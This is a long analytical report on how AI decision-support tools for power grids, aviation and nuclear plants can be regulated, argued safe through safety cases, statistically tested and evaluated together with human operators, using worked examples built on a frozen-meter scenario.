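| 2 | Works in a team with a person and can carry out some decisions and actions under that person's direction or supervision |
| 3 | Decides and acts largely by itself |

A tool that only recommends actions belongs to EASA's level 1B. How much evidence EASA expects depends on the level and on how serious a failure would be. EASA also wants developers to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions for which they designed and tested the AI, and to monitor whether its inputs stay within that range. This monitoring would help when a camera system meets fog it has never encountered, but it would help less with a frozen sensor, because the sensor's readings can all lie within the normal range.

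In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering levels 1 and 2. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have worked on a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. It describes a development process, from specifying the training data to verifying the finished model. Such standards are voluntary, but a regulator can accept one as a way to comply with its rules, which gives developers a strong reason to follow it.

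The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. The agency plans to work within the existing approval system and to introduce AI step by step, starting where the risk is low. It distinguishes AI that is fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in use, which needs different assurance because its behaviour can change after approval. It also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with people and organisations. The roadmap is a plan for the agency's work and does not set a standard for assessing particular tools.

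### Nuclear power

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets safety goals and expects the companies that run nuclear sites to show how they meet them. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study ONR commissioned, found that the underlying principles were strong but that the guidance on applying them needed interpretation and additional reasoning to be useful for AI. ONR set out its approach to AI in April 2024, and that September it published a joint paper with the Canadian and American regulators on developing AI for nuclear use.

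A newer report for the regulator, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), explains why AI is difficult to approve. Developers usually cannot specify everything a trained model should do, and its reasoning is opaque. Analysts therefore struggle to identify how it could cause harm, and testing only partly compensates. Adelard recommends analysing the whole system, including its people and backup equipment, before focusing on the AI component. A weak model may be acceptable if other parts of the system can tolerate its failures.

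Adelard also thinks that assuring a system that keeps learning in operation is probably infeasible in most cases, because it would require showing that every possible change in behaviour was safe. In its report, Adelard therefore mostly assumes that models stay fixed after training. It notes that many proposed nuclear uses are in design and maintenance, where people may find it easier to verify the output.

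Adelard suggests that during live operations, operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who diagnose faults in the AI as they emerge. This is demanding because operators may understand the plant itself less well when they have AI support, as in the simulated chemical plant.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's strategic plan for AI covers 2023 to 2027. It describes levels of autonomy, from AI that gives people insight to AI that operates without them. The plan is mainly about preparing the agency to assess AI, so it adds no requirements for plants, which remain subject to the commission's existing safety rules.

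### Turning the demands into tests

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed research on the most capable general-purpose AI models in critical infrastructure. They describe a "principle-to-procedure gap" in which frameworks call for transparency or human oversight but do not specify when operators should escalate a decision, switch to a fallback or undo an update. Their own list for decision support includes the origin of the data, whether sources are current, detection of conflicts, reported uncertainty, and links to override and fallback actions.

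Thapa and colleagues offer their criteria as a way to judge tools, not as a complete set of rules, and set no pass marks. The tests below use illustrative figures to show how a grid company could apply such criteria and the AI Act's requirements to the line A tool.

| Requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Declared operating conditions | Load a grid layout outside the declared range. The tool must flag it before recommending anything. |
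| Source and age of data | Delay one meter's readings by a minute. The display must show their source and age and mark them as old. |
| Detection of conflict | Set two meters 90 amperes apart when each is accurate to within 20. The tool must report the conflict and show both readings. |
| Reported uncertainty | Collect cases in which the tool gave a 70 to 80 percent chance of an overload. About that share must have had one. |
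| Response deadline | Start an overload in a simulator. The operator and tool must relieve it before the line disconnects. |
| Safe fallback | Cut off half the meters. Within ten seconds, the tool must stop recommending actions and show which readings remain reliable. |
| Logging | Give the log to someone who was not present. That person must be able to reconstruct what the tool received and displayed, and what the operator did. |

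Each test needs difficult versions as well as easy ones. A tool that compares two meters will pass the conflict test above but miss two meters that have frozen at similar values, as the computers on Lufthansa flight 1829 did. The fallback also has to suit the situation. A tool that goes blank during an emergency stops giving bad advice, but it leaves the operator without information unless the ordinary displays still work.

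### One requirement in measurable form

Researchers usually judge a detector by its accuracy or computing time. Thapa and colleagues propose measuring "detection-to-containment latency" instead. They define this as the time from the start of the incident until someone has confirmed that the danger is under control, including the time people need to check the alert, understand it and get approval.

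Suppose line A exceeds its limit at 14:00 and will disconnect at 14:20, but its meter has frozen at a safe value. The tool has to infer the overload from readings on neighbouring lines.

| Step | Minutes | Finished at |
|---|---|---|
| Tool detects the overload and reports the conflict with the meter | 2 | 14:02 |
| Operator confirms that the meter is wrong | 4 | 14:06 |
| Operator compares the remedies and approves switching | 6 | 14:12 |
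| Switches move | 3 | 14:15 |
| Neighbouring meters confirm that the load has fallen | 1 | 14:16 |

The total is 16 minutes, and the operator needs ten of them. A vendor who timed only the software would report two minutes. Making the software twice as fast would save one minute, while a display that helped the operator rule out the frozen meter might save three.

A measurable requirement could then be: "With line A's meter frozen, the operator and tool must bring the load below the limit and confirm this within 18 minutes of the start of the overload, in at least 95 percent of cases." The company would test this in a simulator with its usual staffing and other alarms sounding. If 59 independent trials all succeeded, the company could be 95 percent confident that the requirement was met, provided the trials resembled real operation.

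The requirement also needs a limit on false alarms, for example one per shift. Otherwise, a tool could meet the deadline by raising alarms constantly. Thapa and colleagues warn that a fast detector can fail in practice if it produces too many false alarms or leaves operators unsure what to do.

### How much time and information does an overseer need?

None of the texts specifies how much time an overseer must have. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to override a high-risk system, but a system might satisfy that wording even if the veto period is too short to check anything. The Act also doesn't limit how many alerts one person has to check or how many systems they may oversee.

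The Act is similarly vague about what information an overseer needs. It requires developers to explain a system's abilities and limits and to help people interpret its output, but it does not clearly require a source of information independent of the tool. It also requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a number. The vagueness is understandable because the law covers recruitment software as well as power grids. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but delays to those standards led the EU to postpone the rules.

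Thapa and colleagues point out that companies also have to reconcile separate rules on safety, cybersecurity, privacy and purchasing, which can leave it unclear who approves an update or who may order a switch to the fallback. If a vendor updates the line A tool overnight and it starts to ignore old readings, the vendor, the grid company's software team and the operator on shift could each assume that someone else had checked the update.

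A rule could deal with much of this without setting one deadline for every industry. It could require the company to state how long an operator has for each type of decision, how long operators took in realistic trials, and what information they had from sources other than the tool. If operators needed more time than they had, the company would have to change the tool, the staffing or the division of authority.

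### Firmer rules or more freedom?

One argument for firmer rules is that a tool that only informs people can still contribute to a disaster. Jama Software's *The AI Act's fine line on critical infrastructure* reports that Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties cited India's 2012 blackout, which the article attributes to a miscalculation of peak load. The example is imperfect, since India's official inquiry also blamed a weakened transmission network and states that drew more power than scheduled. But the concern is reasonable, as the Commission itself accepts that a faulty 15-minute forecast of grid imbalances could affect grid stability. Its draft examples still leave such forecasts out of the high-risk category because the link to harm is indirect.

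Buyers also have trouble judging these tools on their own, because vendors can advertise accuracy on clean data and serious failures are too rare for one company to learn much from its own experience. A common test with frozen, late and contradictory readings would let them compare products on the cases that matter most.

The opposing argument is that delay and expense also reduce safety. The Jama Software article notes that AI can spot equipment faults before they grow, and mentions the record number of French nuclear reactors that were out of service for maintenance in 2022. This does not show that AI would have found those faults sooner. The simulated chemical plant is better evidence because AI support helped people there react much faster to the simpler faults. A rule that kept such a tool out of use for years could do more harm than the tool's mistakes.

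Fixed numerical limits can also be wrong for the task. A ten-minute minimum for human review would suit many switching decisions but would rule out aircraft collision warnings. If every small update required full approval again, companies might leave known faults uncorrected.

These objections are strong against rules that prescribe a design or a universal deadline, but weaker against rules that specify what a company must measure and disclose and let it justify the pass mark for each task. Thapa and colleagues similarly urge policymakers to define the evidence they expect instead of relying on high-level principles. The main drawback of requiring these measurements is the cost of simulator trials, which would be hardest on small utilities. They could share results for a common tool, but each would still have to test it with its own staffing and deadlines.

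## What would show that such a system is safe enough?

An alarm tool could pass every test on a company's list and still be unsafe, because the list may omit a fault that matters. Someone has to judge whether the tests were the right ones and what their results prove. In several industries, engineers write out this judgement as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted it later, after their own disasters.

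### A fragment of a safety case

Suppose a grid company wants to introduce an alarm adviser, a tool that reads the meters, warns of overloaded lines and tells the operator which to deal with first. A full safety case would cover many hazards, but this fragment, which uses invented figures, covers only the hazard of a faulty meter hiding an overload.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a line's meter stops reporting or is wrong by more than 5 percent, the adviser marks the line "unreliable" within a minute in at least 99 percent of cases. |
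| Context | The company's present grid layout, with new readings every ten seconds. |
| Argument | A meter can freeze, drift or go silent. The adviser detects each fault at the required rate, so it detects meter faults in general at that rate. |
| Evidence | Engineers inserted each fault 300 times into recorded data. The adviser marked the line in time in all 900 trials. |
| Strongest counter-argument | Two meters that share a power supply can freeze together at matching values. In the trials, only one meter failed at a time. |

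The counter-argument is credible because two vanes froze in this way on Lufthansa flight 1829. The engineers could check the wiring and show that no neighbouring meters share a supply. They could also improve the adviser and repeat the trials with pairs of frozen meters. The easiest response is to narrow the claim to single faults and record the rest as a remaining risk. The narrower claim would be accurate, but the operator would still face the danger, so a reviewer should ask who accepted that risk.

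The argument also leaves out faults other than freezing, drifting and silence. For example, a meter can report the wrong line's current after a wiring mistake. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, suggests judging the evidence in such an argument by how well it justifies belief, and the reasoning steps by logic. Omitting the wiring fault is a flaw in the logic, so another thousand trials of the same three faults would not fix it.

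### AMLAS, SACE and BIG

Researchers at the University of York have developed three methods for building these arguments. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers a single machine-learning component. It takes developers through six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, developers produce evidence and fill in a ready-made argument pattern.

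The most useful step turns a hazard into something engineers can measure. In one example, a self-driving car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct position. For the model, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 percent larger than necessary in any dimension. For the alarm adviser, "do not hide an overload" would become a maximum miss rate for each kind of meter fault, and a requirement that the training data contain enough of those faults. The full process takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a system that brakes for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the output of the AMLAS process.

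AMLAS was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to software that learns by trial and error, like one of the programs in the simulated chemical plant.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole system in eight stages, from defining the operating conditions to verifying the finished system. It requires one argument that the system is safe within those conditions and another that it stays safe outside them. The second is hard to make because the system has to use imperfect sensors to recognise when it has reached their limits. One remedy is a margin, so that a drone approved for winds up to 15 kilometres an hour treats 12 as its limit. Similarly, the alarm adviser could stop ranking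 alarms before it had lost readings from so many meters that its ranking became unsafe.

SACE is meant for systems that can make decisions without direct human control. To use it for a system that only advises, a grid company would have to adapt it and cover the operator in much more detail.

BIG adds an ethical argument above the technical ones, about who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. For example, an adviser that ranks alarms by the number of customers affected will tend to protect cities first, even if a rural line supplies a hospital. Making the software more accurate would not settle whether that ranking is fair. BIG also has a separate part for general-purpose models, such as a language model that explains the alarms. Developers mostly test these models without knowing where they will be used, so the grid company would have to add evidence from its own documents and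 alarms. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety arguments for such models are at an early stage.

None of the three methods supplies a figure for "safe enough". The AMLAS guidance suggests deriving one from the performance of an existing system, from standards or from the views of experts and users. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite that detects wildfires. It must find 95 percent of the active fires it photographs and raise no more false alerts than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. A grid company could require its adviser to miss no more overloads than the current alarm list. That requirement would be too lenient if the current list is poor. It also doesn't settle who should decide what is safe enough, which matters because the engineers who accept a risk are rarely the people who would suffer a blackout.

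### Where uncertainty enters the argument

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for a 2026 safety symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse why safety arguments for autonomous AI leave more doubt than those for conventional systems. They conclude that some doubt will always remain because both the system and its surroundings are complex. To reduce the rest, they recommend modelling what causes what in the system and its environment. Engineers can use these causal models to check more rigorously whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent, and to plan tests.

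For the alarm adviser, a list of hazards might include a frozen meter, a slow data link and a sudden rise in load separately. With a causal model, engineers could see that one storm causes all three. The company would then need a requirement for when they happen together, which is also when the operator most needs the adviser. But engineers can only include causes they have thought of. This is one reason Burton and colleagues want engineers to revisit the assurance argument repeatedly and state openly how strong or weak each claim is.

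*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) mentions three sources of doubt: the choice of top claim, the maturity of the theories behind the argument, and the existence and origin of the evidence. In the fragment above, the claim about marking lines may be the wrong one if operators ignore the mark. The assumption that inserted faults behave like real ones may be weak, and the vendor may have run the trials itself. The University of York's *Managing assurance deficits* calls such gaps in knowledge "assurance deficits". Engineers can never close all of them, but they have to show that the known ones do not create an unacceptable risk.

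Confidence in a claim can also change after approval. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes updating that confidence while the system runs. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, much as Dempster–Shafer theory assigns some support to "don't know". This lets a reviewer tell a claim that the evidence contradicts from one that has had little testing.

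### Bloomfield and Rushby's critique

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) draw on their experience with aircraft and other critical systems to identify three ways AI assurance can fail: it may address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the right ones, or communicate its claims badly. They write mainly about the safety frameworks of companies that build the most advanced models, but much of their critique also applies to an alarm adviser.

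They warn against defining the system as the algorithm alone and leaving out the people, the organisation and the delivery of updates. They say the failures in modern aircraft accidents came from the safety requirements themselves, and that no accident came from failing to verify that the system met them. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the developers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor. An AI adviser could likewise meet its requirements and still be unsafe if nobody had specified what it should do when two meters freeze.

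A second problem is that the reasoning of learned models is opaque, so engineers have to test them from the outside, which Bloomfield and Rushby say gives "very low confidence". They recommend surrounding the model with components that engineers can assure more strongly, such as a runtime monitor. Adding a second, independently developed model would probably also make the system safer, but it is hard to show by how much, because the two models may fail together.

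Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, Assurance 2.0, requires that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. Reviewers record each doubt as a "defeater", such as the one about paired meters, and the developers must refute it or accept it as a remaining risk. Doubts about the smaller claims add up. In the fragment, 300 trials without a miss support a detection rate of 99 percent with 95 percent confidence, which Bloomfield and Rushby interpret as a one-in-twenty chance that the claim is wrong. With three such claims, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15 percent.

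They also want reviewers to ask whether the same evidence would have appeared if the claim were false. Suppose engineers think there is a 50 percent chance that the adviser can detect two meters frozen at the same time. An adviser that can detect this has a 99 percent chance of passing the trials with single faults, and one that cannot has a 90 percent chance. Passing then raises the probability that the adviser can detect it from 50 to only 52 percent. If a trial with paired faults had pass rates of 95 and 5 percent instead, passing it would raise the probability from 50 to 95 percent.

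Bloomfield and Rushby's ideal is a safety case so complete that no conceivable new information would change its conclusion. A learned model is unlikely to meet that standard, but parts of the system around it might. For example, an adviser with no connection to the switches can still mislead the person who operates them, but it cannot operate one by mistake, and testing would not strengthen that argument.

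### How much testing can show

Testing alone is not enough for assurance, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also argue. The arithmetic is simple. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with n passes, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

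(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 passes, the failure rate could therefore still be 1 percent. The same rule applies to hours of operation:

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time in one control room | Time in 100 control rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
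| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

The last row shows the kind of rate engineers require for the most serious failures in aircraft. One company could not collect even the 3 million hours required in the middle row, and a single failure would raise that requirement to 4.7 million. Combining the hours of 100 control rooms is valid only if they all use the same version in similar conditions. After an update, the old hours count only if the company can show that the change did not affect safety.

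Most of those hours also provide little evidence. Suppose the adviser's only dangerous failure is to miss an overload that a faulty meter has hidden, and that such overloads occur once a year. A rate of one failure per million hours then means missing about 0.9 percent of them. Three million hours would include only about 340 hidden overloads, and the adviser would have to detect them all. If engineers could create 340 realistic cases in a simulator, they could collect the same evidence in weeks.

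Knowledge of the design can further reduce the amount of testing needed. If engineers can justify being 90 percent sure that a program has no dangerous fault, then after a million failure-free hours its expected failure rate is at most 0.04 per million hours, however often it would fail if it did have such a fault. Engineers can realistically justify that belief only for simple parts, such as a program that checks whether readings are still arriving, and not for a neural network that is known to make mistakes.

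### How closely must a simulation match reality?

Simulation lets engineers test early, create rare events and avoid endangering anyone. The SACE guidance by Hawkins and colleagues requires engineers to justify that the simulator represents real operation well enough. Using real equipment for part of the simulation, such as meters and data links, can make the data more realistic.

A simulator might imitate a frozen meter by repeating its last reading exactly. The reading on a real meter with the same fault might still vary by an ampere because of electrical noise. An adviser that detects the fault by looking for identical readings would pass every simulated trial and miss the real fault.

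Suppose that 80 percent of real faults resemble the simulated ones and that the adviser misses 0.1 percent of those. If it misses 30 percent of the others, it misses about 6 percent of all real faults. Even a million more trials with the same simulated faults would not reveal this. The engineers need to test different faults. Records of past incidents are a good source of these, including late readings, wrong grid layouts and repairs that someone forgot to enter.

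They can also hold back some real incidents and check whether the simulator predicted how the adviser would perform on them. But real incidents are scarce. If the adviser handled all of 20 incidents correctly, its failure rate on such incidents could still be 14 percent.

Conflicting or degraded data can also change which tool is best. Habli and colleagues describe a test of image classifiers in which the most accurate model changed as haze thickened. A company that compared tools that advise operators on alarms using only clean data could therefore buy the wrong one.

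A mathematical proof requires no sampling, because it covers every case in a model of the system. But the model, like a simulator, can leave out real failures, such as several meters freezing together, and the proof does not cover those failures.

### Why the operator is not an independent safeguard

Multiplying the adviser's error rate by the unaided operator's miss rate underestimates the risk when wrong advice misleads operators. Suppose the advice is wrong for 1 percent of faults, and operators working without it miss 5 percent. Multiplying these rates suggests that 0.05 percent of faults will get wrong advice and also be missed by the operator. But if operators miss 50 percent of faults when the advice is wrong, the actual figure is 0.5 percent.

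| | If errors were independent | With misleading advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong | 1% | 1% |
| Operator misses the fault when advice is wrong | 5% | 50% |
| Both fail | 0.05% | 0.5% |

In 100,000 faults, both would fail 500 times instead of 50. The correct calculation is:

P(both fail) = P(advice wrong) × P(operator misses the fault, given wrong advice)

The error rate of unaided operators does not belong in the safety case for a decision-support system. Using that rate assumes that the advice does not influence operators, even though the system is designed to influence them.

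To keep joint failures to 0.05 percent, the adviser could be wrong 1 percent of the time if its errors and the operators' were independent, but only 0.1 percent of the time with these operators. Showing the lower rate takes 3,000 failure-free trials instead of 300. Under the AMLAS guidance, developers can set less demanding requirements for a model when other components provide a backup, but they should account for automation bias when the backup is a person.

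The adviser may still be worth having. If operators miss only 1 percent of faults when the advice is right, they miss about 1.5 percent overall, compared with 5 percent without the adviser. Two thirds of the remaining misses happen despite correct advice. A safety case has to cover these too, because an operator can override a system that is behaving safely. The SACE guidance by Hawkins and colleagues mentions this danger and cites experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car, so even an operator who notices the error may act too late.

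The 50 percent is the hardest of these figures to know. It can't be taken from the earlier experiments with used-car buyers and pathologists, because grid operators do different work and the two studies measured different things. The true rate could also be much higher when a meter freezes, because the frozen meter can corrupt both the advice and the screen the operator would use to check that advice. The company has to measure the rate with its own operators, in trials where some of the advice is wrong.

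### Do safety cases discipline judgement or justify decisions already made?

Supporters argue that writing a safety case makes engineers find problems while they can still fix them. Habli and colleagues give an example from intensive care, where a model recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. A sudden change in dose can seriously harm a patient. The original model recommended a large change in 35 percent of 2,160 cases, whereas clinicians had made such a change in 3 percent. Guided by AMLAS, the developers added a penalty for large changes and retrained the model, which cut the figure to 8 percent.

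This is good evidence that tracing a hazard back to the training can improve a design. It does not show that patients would do better, and the developers might have found the problem without a safety case. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and write that industries adopt them largely because the approach looks reasonable.

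The best-known example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was already safe after some 30 years of service, and had treated the work as paperwork. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the result "paper safety".

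They see a similar risk in safety cases for advanced AI models, which often argue that a finished system is safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the argument. A grid company could make the same mistake by buying a finished adviser and asking a consultant to write its safety case a month before launch. By then, the company would have signed the contract and trained the staff, so a negative conclusion would be very unwelcome.

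Other critics doubt the value of safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that developers may stop testing as soon as they have one convincing case. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers with a proper safety case collect evidence about risks throughout a system's life and keep testing after release.

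That reply is a fair description of good practice, but it makes the method hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure on doing it badly. Habli also helped to develop the York methods. A more useful check is whether a safety case led to any changes in the system. In the intensive-care example, it led to a change in the model. For the alarm adviser, a reviewer could look at how the engineers responded when someone raised the problem of paired meters. The safety case was useful if they added a comparison with the next substation and ran new trials, but probably not if they only reworded the claim.

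Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in assurance, and recommend "counter-cases", which argue that the system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of a related proposal to review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, because Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. Still, a grid company could try a counter-case cheaply by paying people with no stake in the purchase to write one. It could also decide before the trials which results would make it reject the adviser.

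## How can operator and system be tested together, before and after deployment?

A company has to test operators and tool together to find out how often wrong advice misleads its operators. Engineers at Ohio State University have been developing one approach, Joint Activity Testing, since 2020, mainly for medicine and defence, according to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*. The approach builds on a 1985 argument by David Woods, a member of the group, that a person and a machine have partial, overlapping expertise and can do better together than either can alone, provided designers integrate the two. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the field, calls the group's work promising but not yet definitive.

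### Why accuracy and satisfaction are poor guides

A tool's accuracy does not determine how well operators will do with it, because it also matters which cases the tool gets wrong. Suppose a company tries three tools on 100 cases each, and its operators accept all the right advice:

| | Cases the tool gets right | Errors the operators catch | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool X | 90 | 9 of 10 | 99 |
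| Tool Y | 90 | 2 of 10 | 92 |
| Tool Z | 94 | 1 of 6 | 95 |

Tool X makes mistakes that operators recognise, such as an impossible load value. Tools Y and Z fail mostly when a frozen meter misleads the operators too. A company that compared only accuracy would buy Tool Z, although its operators would do best with Tool X.

Users' impressions are also unreliable. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) cites a study by the evaluation group METR in which software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 percent faster. AI has since improved so much that the slowdown is probably out of date, but people may still misjudge how a tool affects them, as participants in the simulated chemical plant did when they rated their own awareness. Satisfaction is worth measuring anyway, because operators may switch off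 a tool they dislike.

### Varying the case and the advice

A joint test should vary both how hard the case is and how wrong the advice is. For the line A tool, engineers could prepare simulated overloads at three levels of difficulty. Operators would handle some without the tool and others with right, slightly wrong or badly wrong advice. Each operator would see a given overload only once, and the engineers would rotate the advice so that every overload appeared with every kind. They would then count how often the operator and tool relieved the overload before the line disconnected. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

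| Case | No tool | Right advice | Slightly wrong | Badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: all meters work | 95% | 98% | 94% | 88% |
| Medium: one meter is silent | 80% | 93% | 78% | 60% |
| Hard: meters have frozen during an alarm flood | 55% | 85% | 50% | 20% |

Whether the tool helps in hard cases depends on how often its advice is wrong in those cases. If it is badly wrong in 5 percent of them and right in the rest, operators succeed 82 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent without the tool. But frozen meters can both make a case hard and make the advice wrong. If the advice is badly wrong in half of the hard cases, operators succeed 52.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than without the tool. Testers would not see this from the tool's average accuracy over all cases.

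Testers need wrong advice that looks plausible, because any operator would reject an obvious error such as a load of 900 percent. Testers can collect plausible errors from the tool's own records, or produce them by freezing or delaying its inputs.

The proportion of wrong advice also affects how operators behave. If each operator handled one case for every cell of the table, two thirds of the advice would be wrong, and they would soon stop trusting it. To reduce the share of wrong advice to 10 percent, the engineers would have to add 51 routine cases with correct advice for each operator. The test would also need many operators. With 24 operators, a result of 50 percent in any one cell would have a margin of error of about 20 points, so the test could detect only large effects.

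### Nurses with helpful and misleading predictions

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested nurses in this way in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. About 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed intensive-care patients as if monitoring them remotely. According to TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), they worked with ten historical patient cases and three kinds of AI support.

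The nurses saw a patient's data without AI support, with an AI prediction, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or with both. They then rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

Morey and colleagues report in AI Frontiers that nurses performed 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when its predictions were most misleading. Annotating the predictions made no significant difference, although annotations direct attention to data that a nurse could use to check a prediction.

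A fall of more than 100 percent makes sense if the score is the gap between nurses' average ratings for emergency patients and for others. Suppose the averages without AI are 7 and 4, a gap of 3. A fall of 100 percent would mean that the nurses rated both groups the same on average, and a fall of 120 percent would mean that they were slightly more worried about the patients who were not in danger.

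Whether the AI does more harm than good overall depends on how often its predictions mislead. At the middle of each range, a helpful prediction improves performance by 60 percent and a misleading one reduces it by 108 percent. If every prediction were one or the other, nurses would do better on average with the AI as long as fewer than about 36 percent were misleading. This average weights all mistakes equally, but a hospital would care much more about a missed emergency than about needless concern.

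The study is strong evidence that people can follow misleading advice even when they can see the patient's data. It is weaker evidence about experienced staff, because nearly all participants were students and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how much experience protects against bad advice. The ten past cases cover only a small part of what happens on a ward. A grid company could use the same design, but it would have to collect its own data.

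### Assessment at each stage of design

A company that first tests operators and tool together just before launch may find problems it can no longer afford to fix. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, therefore propose a seven-step assessment that designers repeat as a system matures. The designers work through critical scenarios and rate ten areas, including safety, security, human factors and liability, as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. Depending on the result, they change the design and assess it again or develop it further. Stroeve and colleagues illustrate the assessment with a prototype that helps air traffic controllers sequence aircraft.

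In this framework, an AI system's safety depends on the people, procedures and other equipment around it, which is a good reason to involve operators early. One weakness is that designers can accept a "tolerable" rating in one area because of benefits in another, so a company under pressure could use fuel savings to excuse a mediocre safety result. Setting a minimum safety rating beforehand would help. The framework also excludes generative AI and systems that keep learning in use, so it doesn't cover an assistant built on a language model.

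The line A tool might be tested first on recorded data, then with operators in a simulator, then in shadow operation, and finally in live use on a few lines. In shadow operation, the tool receives live data but operators do not see its advice. This safely tests how well the tool works with real meters, but not how operators would respond to it.

### Tracing a failure between operator and tool

Designers can look for some joint failures before they have anything to test. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, treat the operator and the tool as two decision loops, each of which repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. Their method has five steps:

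1. Draw both loops in one diagram.
2. Mark every point where information passes between the person and the machine.
3. Go through a list of general failures at each point. For example, the output might be inaccurate, biased, unstable, or wrong about its own certainty. The person might misuse it or stop using it.
4. Describe each failure in terms of the actual task.
5. Trace its causes backwards and its effects forwards through the diagram.

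Larwood and colleagues apply this to an imaginary tool that advises controllers where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. If the recommended sequence keeps changing or takes too long to understand, controllers may learn to ignore the tool (under-reliance) or may accept its advice without understanding it (over-reliance).

The method also applies to conflicting sensors on line A. Suppose the line is at 108 percent of its limit but its meter has frozen at 84. The tool calculates the load from neighbouring meters and gets 108. The stated standard deviation is 1 percentage point for the meter and 5 for the calculation.

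Larwood and colleagues warn that a tool that ignores the certainty of its inputs will struggle when an uncertain input contradicts a very certain one. In this case, though, using the stated certainty makes the estimate worse. A plain average would be 96 percent, while weighting by precision gives 85 percent, because the frozen meter is still weighted by the high precision in its specification. Either way, the tool shows a safe load and gives no warning. Tracing the failure backwards shows that the tool doesn't check whether its inputs agree. The two inputs differ by 24 points, nearly five times the standard deviation expected for that difference, so the tool should report a conflict before it combines them.

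Reporting the conflict creates new points where the exchange can fail:

| What passes between them | Possible failure | Effect | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool warns of a conflict | Warning appears and disappears as readings fluctuate | Operator learns to ignore it | Keep the warning until the readings have agreed for a minute |
| Tool shows its evidence | Screen lists 40 readings | Operator runs out of time or accepts the advice unchecked | Show both load figures, their sources and one useful check |
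| Tool recommends a remedy | Recommendation changes while the operator is checking it | Operator approves a plan that is out of date | Freeze the plan during the check and mark any change |
| Operator rejects the meter | Tool continues to use its readings | Next recommendation repeats the mistake | Exclude the meter until a technician clears it |

The situation in the third row arises because the loops run at different speeds. A tool that recalculates every ten seconds can revise its advice 24 times during a four-minute check. Simulator tests can then show whether the changes work with real operators. The method cannot guarantee a complete list, and Larwood and colleagues do not claim that theirs is complete.

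### Rechecking assumptions about people

Every such design depends on assumptions about what people will do. The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot, which needs the driver to stay vigilant while the car does most of the driving. Designers should have evidence that ordinary drivers can do this. Such assumptions may also stop being true after launch.

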